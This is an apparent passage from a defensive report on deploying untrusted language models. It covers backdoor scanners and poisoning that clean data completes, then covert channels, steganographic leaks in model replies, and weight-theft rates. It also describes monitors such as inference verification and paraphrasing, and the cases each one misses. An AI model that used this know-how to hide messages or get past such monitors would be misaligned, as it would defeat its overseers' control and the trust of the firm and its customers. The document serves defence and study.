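These are good results for a method that needs no example of the trigger. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and most misses occurred because the scanner failed to isolate the trigger or rank it among the top ten. But the clean sample had only 13 models. By the same reasoning as for the 3,000 prompts, finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21 percent. A company screening hundreds of models would want a much more precise estimate.

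Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence and says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers, that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, and that the method has no formal guarantee. The scanner's last step also needs a way to measure changed behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, they measured how similar the answers were, and for those that affected code, they used a vulnerability checker. A backdoor that made engineering advice slightly worse would need its own measure, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

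Triggers based on meaning are harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise, that a backdoored model leaks its trigger, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test covered only the leak, not the rest of the scanner, and used simpler sampling than Microsoft's. But a topic has no fixed string to memorise, so the weak result isn't surprising.

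Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the hostile action and only has to find what triggers it, which is a large advantage. Their methods recovered meaning-based triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

A deployer who fine-tunes a model might screen the training data as well as the weights, for example by training a copy of the model on the suspect data alone and checking whether it misbehaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can miss a backdoor completely.

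Researchers told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the unaltered model had written for users with other names or no name. With these added, the trained copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never in the control prompts. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not produce the effect.

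The trick also works without hidden signals in numbers. When the poison was real but obsolete bird names, adding clean examples raised the rate at which the model adopted a 19th-century persona for Michael from 8.1 to 71.9 percent. A more worrying test used examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, with an instruction that openly asked for this. Adding clean examples raised the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 6.7 to 15.7 percent under that instruction, but didn't change it under a normal one.

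Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. Let a be the part of the strange behaviour that the model associates with the task (continuing lists) and b the part it associates with the trigger (Michael). In a stripped-down version, the two kinds of data require

$$\text{poisoned: } a + b = 1, \qquad \text{clean: } a = 0$$

With poisoned data alone, many values of a and b fit, and training tends to put most of the weight on the task, so the behaviour hardly shows in unrelated conversations with Michael. Adding clean examples rules out the task as the cause, which leaves b = 1.

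If the engineering firm buys a set of training examples, tests it in isolation and then mixes it with its own clean records, the firm could complete the backdoor itself, using data it knows to be harmless. Clarke and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in one training run, so their result doesn't show that later training on clean data would activate a backdoor in a downloaded model. But it does mean the firm should test the final model it intends to use, even if it has carefully checked everything that went into it.

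### What a pass is worth

A failed test is strong evidence against a model. If the scanner finds a short string that makes the model write twice as many vulnerabilities, the firm should reject the model whatever the explanation. How much the firm can rely on a pass depends on what attackers do.

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in a hundred has a backdoor. If every backdoor resembled the fixed-output ones in Microsoft's main test, the scanner would miss about 12 percent of them, and a pass would cut the risk from 1 percent to about 0.12 percent. If half of them used triggers the scanner can't detect, a pass would cut the risk only to about 0.56 percent. If all of them did, the risk would stay at 1 percent. Attackers can read Microsoft's paper, so the firm can't assume that their backdoors will resemble the ones in the test.

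Nobody knows how likely a released model is to contain a learned backdoor before it is tested. Matsuoka found no publicly confirmed case as of August 2026, but this is only weak evidence for a low estimate because the tools for finding such backdoors don't yet work well.

When the firm screens a model, it can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file to show that the weights in use are the ones it tested. It can state a maximum failure rate for ordinary inputs, provided it runs the tests in its actual scaffold and after any fine-tuning. It can also report that its scanner found no trigger of the kind it was built to find. But it can't certify that no trigger exists, so it has to design its scaffold as if a model that passed every test might still be compromised.

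## Confinement, covert channels and how much can leak

The engineering firm needs useful work from a program it can't trust. Programmers faced the same problem in the early 1970s, when a business might run another company's proprietary program on its own confidential data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run such a program so that it could pass information only to its caller, the program that invoked it.

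Lampson assumed that the computer already stopped the borrowed program from opening files without permission. The program could still harm its caller by doing the job badly, or by leaking data the caller had legitimately given it to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical fix for bad work except certifying the program, but noted that wrong outputs at least leave the caller with evidence. Leaks generally leave none, so Lampson concentrated on them.

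### Lampson's channels

Storage channels use anything the computer stores that the borrowed program can write and its owner can read. The program might save the data in its owner's directory, or in a temporary file that its owner reads before the system deletes it. If the program keeps memory between calls, it can hold the data and return it when its owner next calls the program.

A less obvious storage channel needs only permission to read. Some systems won't let one program open a file while another is using it. The borrowed program can therefore send one bit by either holding a file open or leaving it closed, and its owner can read the bit by trying to open the file. With two more files to mark when each bit is ready and when the owner has received it, the program can send any number of bits.

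A legitimate channel is one that the program is supposed to use. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's services, which the owner has to see and in which the program can encode data through the amount. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for things that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the computer. The borrowed program can signal to its owner by alternating between heavy calculation and reading from disk, while the owner runs another program on the same machine and watches it speed up and slow down. Other users' activity makes the signal noisy, but a suitable code will still get the message through, however slowly, as long as the borrowed program has any effect on the machine's performance.

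A recollection on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, describes a working channel of this sort that used the delays when a computer fetches data from disk. Its author concluded that any shared resource is a channel if one program's use of it can make another wait.

All three kinds have counterparts at the engineering firm:

| Channel | Lampson's example | At the engineering firm |
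|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file the owner reads later | The working folder, if notes survive from one job to the next |
| Legitimate | The bill | A reply to a customer, or code in a product |
| Covert | The load on the computer | How long a customer waits for a reply |

### The price of closing them

Under Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, a confined program keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program. This would work but is impractical because a program needs the operating system even to read its input. His more realistic transitivity rule requires the system to confine any program that a confined program calls, unless the confined program's caller trusts it. The operating system can't be confined, so the caller has to trust it to block every leak. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list all the channels in even a moderately complex system.

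To block the legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, which means that the caller decides what goes into them. For instance, the owner of the borrowed program could publish the program's prices, and the caller could work out the bill. The operating system could slow the program down or add unnecessary disk accesses until its load on the machine matched a pattern chosen by the caller. Masking can take a lot of computing resources, so Lampson also suggested a less demanding alternative, accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

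Lipner's *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975) suggested a way to prove that an operating system stops borrowed programs from leaking data through storage. This left channels that depend on the program and its owner both being able to observe the passage of time. Hook's lecture slides, *Confinement* (2007), quote Lipner's verdict that the storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little effect on performance, whereas closing the covert channel seemed to carry "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Multics, for example, would have had to reserve processor time for some users and leave it idle when they didn't need it.

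Unlike Lampson's caller, the engineering firm would find timing signals easier to deal with than the legitimate channel. It can easily deal with most timing signals by sending all its replies at five o'clock. The legitimate channel is very hard to close because the firm uses a model precisely to avoid writing the replies itself, whereas Lampson's caller could calculate the bill without the borrowed program's help.

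### Noninterference

Information can leak even when a system obeys its permission rules. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls proving that an experimental secure operating system obeyed the standard access rules. Its designer then explained how a secret process could signal to a less secret one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the rules covered only reading and writing files.

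Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the goal directly. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users of a system, and let p_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Write w_u for what user u sees after the sequence w. Then G does not interfere with another group, G′, if

$$[[w]]_u = [[p_G(w)]]_u \quad \text{for every } w \text{ and every } u \text{ in } G'$$

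This means the people in G′ see exactly what they would have seen if the people in G had done nothing. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, describes this as a requirement that no action in one domain can influence what can later be observed in another.

No useful model can meet this standard towards the people who read its answers, because its purpose is to influence what they see. If we deleted everything the firm's model did, the customer who asked about the bracket would get no reply.

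The firm might settle for something weaker and require only that its confidential files have no influence on the reply. Let f be the process that produces the reply, X the confidential file and Z everything else that goes in. Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, a set of lecture notes, gives the condition for systems without randomness:

$$f(X_0, Z) = f(X_1, Z) \quad \text{for all } X_0, X_1 \text{ and } Z$$

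This is often too strict as well. A login screen has to respond differently to right and wrong passwords, so its output depends on the secret, and every failed guess reveals a little about it. Practical systems therefore need declassification, a rule specifying which information derived from a secret may be released. The firm has to declassify whether the bracket will hold, because the answer comes from the project file. But if the model may send that answer in ordinary English, it can also leak whatever it encodes in its choice of words.

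The scaffold also can't enforce noninterference by watching the model work. As Purdue University's notes explain, noninterference compares what a program does on different inputs, and a monitor observes only one run. The log of a reply doesn't show whether the model would have worded it differently if the file had contained a different secret. Programmers can sometimes prove noninterference by analysing source code, but a model's weights contain nothing comparable to analyse.

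The firm can still get noninterference for secrets that a job doesn't require. The scaffold can start each job with an empty working folder, give the model only that customer's project files, and erase everything afterwards. Because the weights don't change while the model is in use, nothing from one customer's files can then reach another customer's reply, except through timing effects on shared machines. This holds however badly the model is compromised, but it doesn't protect secrets in the files the model needs for the job.

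### When the caller passes the output on

The firm has confined its model by Lampson's definition, because the model gives text only to the scaffold that called it. Confinement doesn't limit what the caller does with the text, and the firm sends some of it to customers and ships some of it in products.

This mattered less in Lampson's setting, where a business that borrowed a program kept the results. The exception was the bill, which could leak information because the program's owner had to see it. A letter to a customer who is working with the attacker can leak information in the same way, but it may run to several hundred words, and nobody at the firm knows in advance what it should contain.

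A leak to that customer therefore breaks no rule of confinement. For example, the model could word a correct, polite answer about a bracket so that it encodes the price the firm plans to bid for a contract. This would break no rule whether or not the person who sends the letter could notice the hidden message.

Code gives the attacker a wider channel and better cover. A model can write the same function in many ways, so its choices can carry information. Once the engineer accepts the code and the firm releases it, anyone who obtains the product can examine it, so the attacker doesn't need to write to the firm and leaves no suspicious correspondence. Shipping only the compiled version would help, since compiling discards comments and many names, but plenty of other choices survive. Extending Lampson's transitivity rule to the released program would require confining it on every machine that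 runs it.

Goguen and Meseguer intended their definition to cover systems with manual parts, so the firm can draw the boundary around its staff as well as its software. With that boundary, the model clearly interferes with the customers. Their framework doesn't cover what people learn outside the system or infer from information they are allowed to have. A narrow boundary could therefore make the firm look secure even if the secret left the firm by post.

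For routine letters, the firm could use a form of masking. It would write a standard reply and let the model choose only between "will hold" and "won't hold", which would limit the leak to one bit per letter. Customers with unusual questions would have to wait for an engineer.

### Measuring a leak

Noninterference either holds or fails. Once the firm accepts that it fails, it can use information theory to measure how much can leak. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) sets out the standard measures. One is entropy, H(X), the average surprise in an outcome X, measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Microsoft's scanner uses entropy to judge how predictable a model's output is.

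A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A key of 256 random binary digits has an entropy of 256 bits, because nobody can predict any of the digits from the others.

The factory model that can output only "accept" or "reject" could leak a secret by letting the secret, rather than the condition of the parts, determine which ones it rejects. If it rejected half the parts, each answer could carry 1 bit. If it has to keep to a normal-looking rejection rate of 1 percent, each answer can carry at most about 0.08 bits on average. At that rate, with an ideal code, someone who sees the results could recover a 256-bit key after about 3,200 parts.

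Noise reduces the amount that gets through. If a human inspector overrules some of the model's decisions, the observer is left with some uncertainty about what the model sent. Write X for what the model sends, Y for what the observer receives, and H(X | Y) for the remaining uncertainty. The information that arrives is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Channel capacity, C, is the largest value the sender can achieve by changing how often it uses each symbol:

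$$C = \max_{P(X)} I(X;Y)$$

Dividing the information by the average time per symbol before taking the maximum gives a capacity in bits per second. For a language model, bits per token are often easier to count. A defender can lower the capacity per second by slowing the channel or adding noise, but Moskowitz and Kang showed that both usually make the system worse for honest users.

Moskowitz and Kang also warned against relying on capacity alone, because it describes only the long-run rate. In one example, a program can send its first bit in one tick of the clock, but the next bit takes two ticks, then four, then eight. The rate falls towards zero over time, so the capacity is zero, but the program can still send four bits in 15 ticks without error. They therefore proposed a "small message criterion", which would specify how long a message the system may leak, in how much time and how accurately.

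### What the US government tolerated

In 1985 the US Defense Department published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, often called the Orange Book. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, defines a covert channel more broadly than Lampson did, as any channel a process can exploit to transfer information against the security policy. That would include a secret hidden in a permitted letter. It also gives some rates:

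| Maximum rate of the channel | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | High, and out of place in a system that anyone calls secure |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Above 1 bit every 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit its use where possible |

The upper figure came from the computer terminals of the time, many of which ran at about 100 bits per second. The Defense Department tolerated slow channels because they came from the basic design of shared computers, and slowing them further would also have slowed legitimate users.

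Millen points out that these rates were never more than guidelines. Hardware channels that carry thousands of bits per second later turned out to be almost unavoidable. Millen also gives the example of a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in eight and a half minutes at the supposedly acceptable rate of one bit per second. At that rate, one terabyte of data would take about 250,000 years to leak.

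People long wondered whether anyone used covert channels outside the laboratory. Millen reports that Bob Morris answered with just "Yes" when the question came up at a workshop.

### Short secrets and long ones

Suppose the firm's model can hide 0.03 bits in each token, or one bit in about 33 tokens. This assumption is cautious by some standards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume nearly five hidden bits per word, more than a hundred times as much. Even at 0.03 bits per token, a model that writes 50 tokens a second would leak 1.5 bits per second, slightly more than the acceptable rate in the Orange Book.

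The number of tokens needed is the length of the secret divided by the hidden bits per token. For a 256-bit key and for one terabyte of model weights, which is 8 × 10¹² bits, that gives

$$\frac{256}{0.03} \approx 8{,}500 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{0.03} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{14} \text{ tokens}$$

If a typical reply has 300 tokens, 29 replies are enough for the key. Now suppose the firm imposes a rate limit so that no more than 100,000 tokens a day can reach any outsider:

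| Secret | Size in bits | Tokens needed | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bid below $100 million, to the nearest $1,000 | 17 | 570 | 8 minutes |
| An encryption key | 256 | 8,500 | 2 hours |
| A ten-page report, as plain text | 240,000 | 8 million | 80 days |
| One terabyte of weights | 8 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 7 million years |

The limit makes stealing the terabyte infeasible but hardly delays stealing the key. To protect the key by limiting output, the firm would have to keep the total below 8,500 tokens for as long as the key remained in use, which might be years.

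The firm in the example keeps keys out of the model's input, which is much better protection. An organisation that can't do so could change its keys often. At 100,000 tokens a day, spread evenly, a model could leak about 125 bits an hour. If the organisation changed the key hourly, the attacker would get less than half of it and would still have far too many possibilities to try. But the firm can't change its bid every hour, and the model could leak the bid in only 570 tokens, about the length of two replies.

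Size alone may not protect a huge archive, because a model that has read part of it can pick out the one tolerance, price or name that the attacker wants and send only that. Rate limits protect a large secret when the attacker needs most of it, as with model weights.

### How compression changes the large figure

Brown and colleagues studied the theft of weights from a company that sells access to its model. In their scenario an attacker has already broken into the server and can read the weights, but has to smuggle them out inside ordinary answers to accounts that the attacker controls. A downloaded open-weight model has no such secret to lose, since its weights are public, but a deployer may have other large secrets. The time needed, in days, is

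$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can hide data.

The paper's example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. The attacker has 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and can use a tenth of that text to carry the weights. Without compression, the theft takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing the weights to one thirty-second of their size cuts this to about 190 days. If the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing each day, the attacker's chance of finishing undetected is (1 − 0.001)^T, where T is the number of days the theft takes. Compression raises that chance from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent.

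Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but usually by no more than about four times, because the compressed model has to keep working. A thief can compress the weights further and repair the damage later. The researchers split the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After decompressing the weights, they trained the model further to restore its abilities.

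Brown and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. At 1.15 bits per weight, down from 16, its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. They call this 16-fold compression, though the figures work out nearer to 14-fold. The repair training used about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6, about the score expected from guessing, so the compressed weights had preserved most of the model's knowledge.

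At 0.58 bits per weight, about 28-fold compression, the score dropped to 48.4. The 32-fold figure in the theft calculation therefore assumes a noticeably damaged copy, unless larger models compress better. Some evidence suggests they do. A Llama model with 70 billion weights showed very little error at 0.1 bits per weight, or 160-fold compression. But the researchers measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and didn't test whether the model still worked.

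For the firm's hypothetical terabyte, 14-fold compression would reduce the 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens to about 1.9 × 10¹³. Sending them at 100,000 tokens a day would still take roughly half a million years, and even with 160-fold compression it would take about 46,000. A small deployer's rate limit therefore leaves an enormous safety margin, but a provider that serves millions of people lacks that margin because an attacker with many accounts can collect a billion words a day. The random key can't be compressed because it contains no pattern, so the figure for it remains 8,500 tokens.

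Brown and colleagues call strict upload limits one of the simplest and most effective defences against weight theft. They also trained a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this increased the compressed size by only 3 to 10 percent. The kind of output matters far more. If each account also receives one image a day, their formula predicts that stealing the uncompressed weights would take about 118 days, and stealing the compressed ones less than four. All these times assume that a tenth of the output can carry hidden data without anyone noticing.

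## Steganography: hidden messages in ordinary answers

Steganography hides a message inside an innocent-looking one so that nobody suspects it is there. Encryption hides a message's content but leaves its existence obvious. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) mentions a British police force that learned the difference when criminals began reacting to the presence of encrypted radio signals nearby. Encryption alone would not help a compromised model at the engineering firm, because a block of gibberish in a letter about a bracket would alarm the employee who has to send it.

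### The prisoners' problem

The modern study of steganography began in 1983 with a puzzle from Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories. *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) describes two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden reads all their letters and will put both of them in solitary confinement at the first sign of a code, so their letters must look ordinary while carrying the plan. The usual assumption, borrowed from cryptography, is that the warden knows their method but not the secret key they share.

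According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the prisoners as a cover story to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report, for example, how many missiles were there but not where they were. Each country had to work out whether the other could use its equipment to smuggle forbidden data past the monitors. A deployer that runs a possibly compromised model inside its own tooling is in much the same position.

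Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* describes a way to hide a message inside one that the host can read. Each readable message carries extra bits to prove that it is genuine, and the sender can use some of those bits for a hidden message instead, leaving the readable part unchanged. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel could be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

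Watermarking also hides information. A film company may put the same mark in every copy to show who owns the film, or a different mark in each copy to trace whoever leaks it. An opponent who knows a watermark exists still has to destroy it, whereas the warden only has to notice a hidden message. Watermarks therefore need to survive alteration, which leaves little room for information. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the best schemes for language models at about one bit per block of text. Steganography in text that nobody alters can carry almost as many bits as the text has entropy.

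### How well a message can hide

Anderson and Petitcolas regretted that steganography had nothing like Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of secrecy. A first version of one appeared the same year. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a later report on that work, treats the warden's job as a choice between two explanations for a letter. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an innocent sender writes the letter x, and P_S(x) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. Relative entropy measures how far apart the two are:

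$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x) \log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

D is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if D is at most ε bits, and perfectly secure if D is zero.

The warden can make two mistakes. Write α for the probability of a false alarm about an innocent letter, and β for the probability of missing a hidden message. Sorting letters into two piles can't make the two senders easier to tell apart than the letters themselves do, which leads to

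$$\alpha \log_2 \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha) \log_2 \frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \leq \varepsilon$$

If the warden never raises a false alarm, α is 0. The first term disappears and the second becomes log₂(1/β), so

$$\beta \geq 2^{-\varepsilon}$$

Suppose a compromised model's replies differ from honest ones by 0.01 bits each. A detector that never raises a false alarm will miss a single reply at least 99.3 percent of the time. If the replies are independent and the model hides something in all of them, the relative entropies add up, and after n replies the floor is

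$$\beta_n \geq 2^{-0.01n}, \qquad \beta_{100} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \beta_{1000} \geq \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

Tolerating a few false alarms doesn't help the warden much. If the warden accepts a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the floor after 100 replies falls only from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

A real detector may do far worse than these floors, but the best possible test approaches them in the long run. A patient defender who knows what honest replies look like will therefore eventually catch a model that leaks all the time. The attacker can respond by leaking less often or hiding the messages better. If ε is zero, the defender learns nothing from any number of replies.

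Some schemes leave detectors with almost no advantage over guessing. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), detectors trained to spot hidden messages were right about 50 percent of the time. Three human judges, who saw 250 texts with hidden messages and 250 without, also struggled to tell them apart. Rinberg and colleagues restate a known theorem that if one-way functions exist, then for any fast detector there is a scheme whose output it flags hardly more often than ordinary text, though the scheme may be slow.

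But these results don't show that weights alone can hide messages so well. Such schemes rely on special software that hides the message while picking the tokens, whereas at the engineering firm the scaffold picks them. So hostile weights can influence the choice only through the probabilities they produce.

### Nothing honest to compare with

Cachin assumes that everyone, including the warden, knows both sets of probabilities. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) calls assumptions like this rather unrealistic, since they require knowing exactly how plausible any possible text is. Cachin also warns against trusting the mathematics too far, because a scheme's security depends on how accurately someone has described innocent letters. For example, if innocent letters consisted of random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly hidden among them, but no warden would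 let prisoners send random bits.

A deployer whose only model is the suspect one has no such description of normal replies. The firm may have thousands of the model's replies on file, but if the model has been leaking its weights in them from the start, a test that compares new replies with old ones will find nothing unusual. Letters that staff wrote before the firm adopted the model contain no hidden messages from it, but they differ from any model's letters in so many ways that a detector would flag every reply. Replies from another developer's model would also differ too much to be a useful comparison.

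Tampering is easier to check for if somebody altered a well-known model after its release, because the firm can download the original and compare it with its own copy. But harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's choice of words, so a difference in wording is only weak evidence of tampering.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, found the same difficulty in the working notes that models write while solving problems. To collect a sample of innocent notes, someone must first decide which notes are innocent, and that is what the test was supposed to establish. They suggest looking at what people or programs do with a message. A hidden message should help a receiver who can decode it more than it helps an equally capable reader who can't. The difference is the steganographic gap:

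$$\Delta = I_{\text{receiver}} - I_{\text{trusted reader}}$$

Each I is how much a reader's performance at some task improves after reading the message. Suppose a competitor who receives the firm's letters guesses its bids correctly 70 percent of the time, up from 10 percent without them, while a trusted reader improves only from 10 to 12 percent. The gap is 60 minus 2, or 58 percentage points. Measuring this gap works even when the message is perfectly hidden, and Anwar and colleagues did so successfully in controlled tests on models' reasoning, where they could observe both readers. The engineering firm can't watch what a customer does with a letter. It might become suspicious after losing several contracts by narrow margins, but by then the secrets would already have leaked.

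### Leaks trained into the weights

Researchers have trained models to leak short secrets in fluent text, for example in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026). The paper's findings on detection are more useful to a deployer than its demonstration that such leaks are possible.

Output statistics turned out to be a poor way to detect leaks. Westphal and colleagues proved lower bounds on how far a leak has to shift a model's probabilities. In one worked example, a leak of 10 bits per token needs a shift of only about 0.04 bits of relative entropy per token, much less than they expect from ordinary fine-tuning. The example assumes a convenient spread of probabilities, and in the experiments the models leaked only one bit per token. Over a 300-token reply, 0.04 bits per token would add up to more than 11 bits. A defender who knew the model's probabilities without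 the leak would soon notice that shift, but one with only a rough idea of them would probably attribute it to fine-tuning.

Poor performance is not a reliable warning either. Some of the leaking models lost a great deal of general ability, but the least affected dropped by only about three percentage points on standard tests.

The model's internal activity revealed much more. The researchers put dummy secrets into 1,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers called linear probes to recover each secret from the numbers inside the model as it wrote. In the last layer, the probes got 95 to 100 percent of the bits right for most of the leaking models, compared with about 60 percent for the unaltered originals and 50 percent for guessing. In an uncompromised model, an irrelevant secret should have little effect on the final stage of choosing a word.

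These probes required knowing how the model encoded its secrets. A second set, which didn't, also found a stronger trace of the secret in almost all the leaking models than in the originals. The signal persisted in models that had received ordinary training alongside the training to leak, and usually even in a control experiment where nobody could have decoded the secret from the output.

A firm that runs the model itself can inspect its internal activity, so it could try these probes. It would also need a clean copy of the original model for comparison, which doesn't exist if the original developer is the attacker. Like the detectors for sleeper agents, the probes work only if someone supplies the trigger, which in these experiments was a secret in the prompt, openly labelled as one.

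### Replaying the server's work

Companies that sell access to their models face the kind of weight theft that Brown and colleagues studied, through a hijacked server. Unlike the engineering firm, such a company trusts its weights and knows exactly what they should produce. Rinberg and colleagues use this knowledge in a method called inference verification:

1. A trusted gateway records each prompt and reply, the versions of the model and the code, and the seed. The seed is the starting number from which the server generates the random numbers it uses to pick tokens.
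2. A separate verification server, with a trusted copy of the model, draws a random sample of these records. The attacker must have no way of predicting or influencing the sample.
3. The verification server runs the prompt and the finished reply through the model in one pass. This gives the probability of every possible token at each position, given the tokens actually sent before it.
4. Using the seed, it recreates the random numbers and works out which token an honest server would have picked at each position.
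5. It compares those tokens with the ones in the reply and flags any difference that normal computing errors are unlikely to explain.

The single pass in the third step is typically three to ten times faster than generating text. It also makes the comparison more reliable, because if the verification server wrote a new reply from scratch, one different word near the beginning would change everything after it.

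Even an honest server's output won't perfectly match the verification server's. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition, which varies with how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the server picks. In the experiments, the verification server would accept more than one token at about 2 percent of positions. An attacker can hide data only in the choice among acceptable tokens, and a position with k of them can carry at most log₂ k bits, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two.

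On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the method cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent of the original amount. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The method protects small secrets much less. If the 0.5 percent refers to the roughly 16 bits that a freely chosen token can carry, the limit is 0.08 bits per token, and a 256-bit key could leak in about 3,200 tokens.

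Rinberg and colleagues give two figures for their false-alarm rate. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, a hundred times smaller. Their graphs show the rate in percent, so they probably meant the smaller figure. This matters because they count false alarms per token. If the errors were independent, a rate of 1 percent would produce at least one false alarm in about 95 percent of honest 300-token replies, while a rate of 0.01 percent would do so in about 3 percent.

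Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent per token adds up over time. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, ran the earlier detector on honest streams of 250 replies from four models, and it raised an alarm on 98.4 to 100 percent of them. It also missed every stream from one kind of attack. Rinberg and colleagues had not said how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm, so the later researchers raised one at the first token in the most serious category. Under that rule, so many false alarms are to be expected, because the test sets of 250 honest replies contained between about 52,000 and 112,000 tokens, enough for 5 to 11 false alarms at the 0.01 percent rate.

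Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a detector that accumulates evidence from whole replies. They first estimate how often an honest reply contains a mismatch of a certain size, and take a cautious upper limit, q. The evidence starts at 1, and after each reply they multiply it by

$$E = 1 + \lambda (A - q)$$

A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ, which is set using only earlier replies, determines how strongly each reply counts. For example, if q is 0.1 and λ is 2, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.8 and a clean reply multiplies it by 0.8. With an honest server, the average factor is at most 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. By a theorem, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring continues. The full detector averages seven such calculations for mismatches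 of different sizes. Including an allowance for errors in estimating q, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

No honest stream set off this detector in the tests. When the attacker couldn't see the seed, the detector caught every one of the attacker's streams, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed could hide better. At about 0.026 bits per token, the detector caught all such streams from one Qwen model, but it caught none from another even at 0.030 bits. The guarantee against false alarms no longer holds if the mix of prompts or the serving software changes, unless the company remeasures the honest rates.

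Replay catches a tampered server, but it doesn't solve the engineering firm's problem, which is compromised weights. The trusted copy has the same weights, so it will reproduce the leaking reply and the verification server will find a match. Rinberg and colleagues say in a footnote that their method gives no protection when a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour, and the same is true of any other secret. The firm can't use a different model for the replay, because even two uncompromised models would constantly differ in their wording. The firm can still use replay to check that nobody has tampered with the software that picks tokens, where the best-hidden schemes operate.

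### Rewriting every reply

Someone who can't detect a hidden message may still be able to destroy it by rewording the text. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of a censor who changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" A deployer can do the same by having a second model reword every reply before it goes out.

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, measured how well this works. They hid messages in answers from two models of about 7 billion weights and confirmed that a receiver could read them. A smaller model then reworded the answers, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. The long messages carried about one bit for every token of the answer, and the short ones carried between one and four bits in all. The researchers also compared rewriting everything with rewriting only the answers that a detector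 flagged. Each figure in the table is out of 104:

| Answers rewritten | Long messages stopped | Short messages stopped | Clean answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 104 | 103 | 104 |
| Those a sensitive detector flagged | 104 | 72 | 35 |
| Those a cautious detector flagged | 51 | 1 | 1 |

Rewriting worked almost every time the software applied it, and most of the failures came from the detector. The cautious detector missed nearly all short messages because they change only a few words. If the engineering firm wants this protection, it should rewrite every reply. It should also strip out invisible characters, because doing so removed every message of a third kind.

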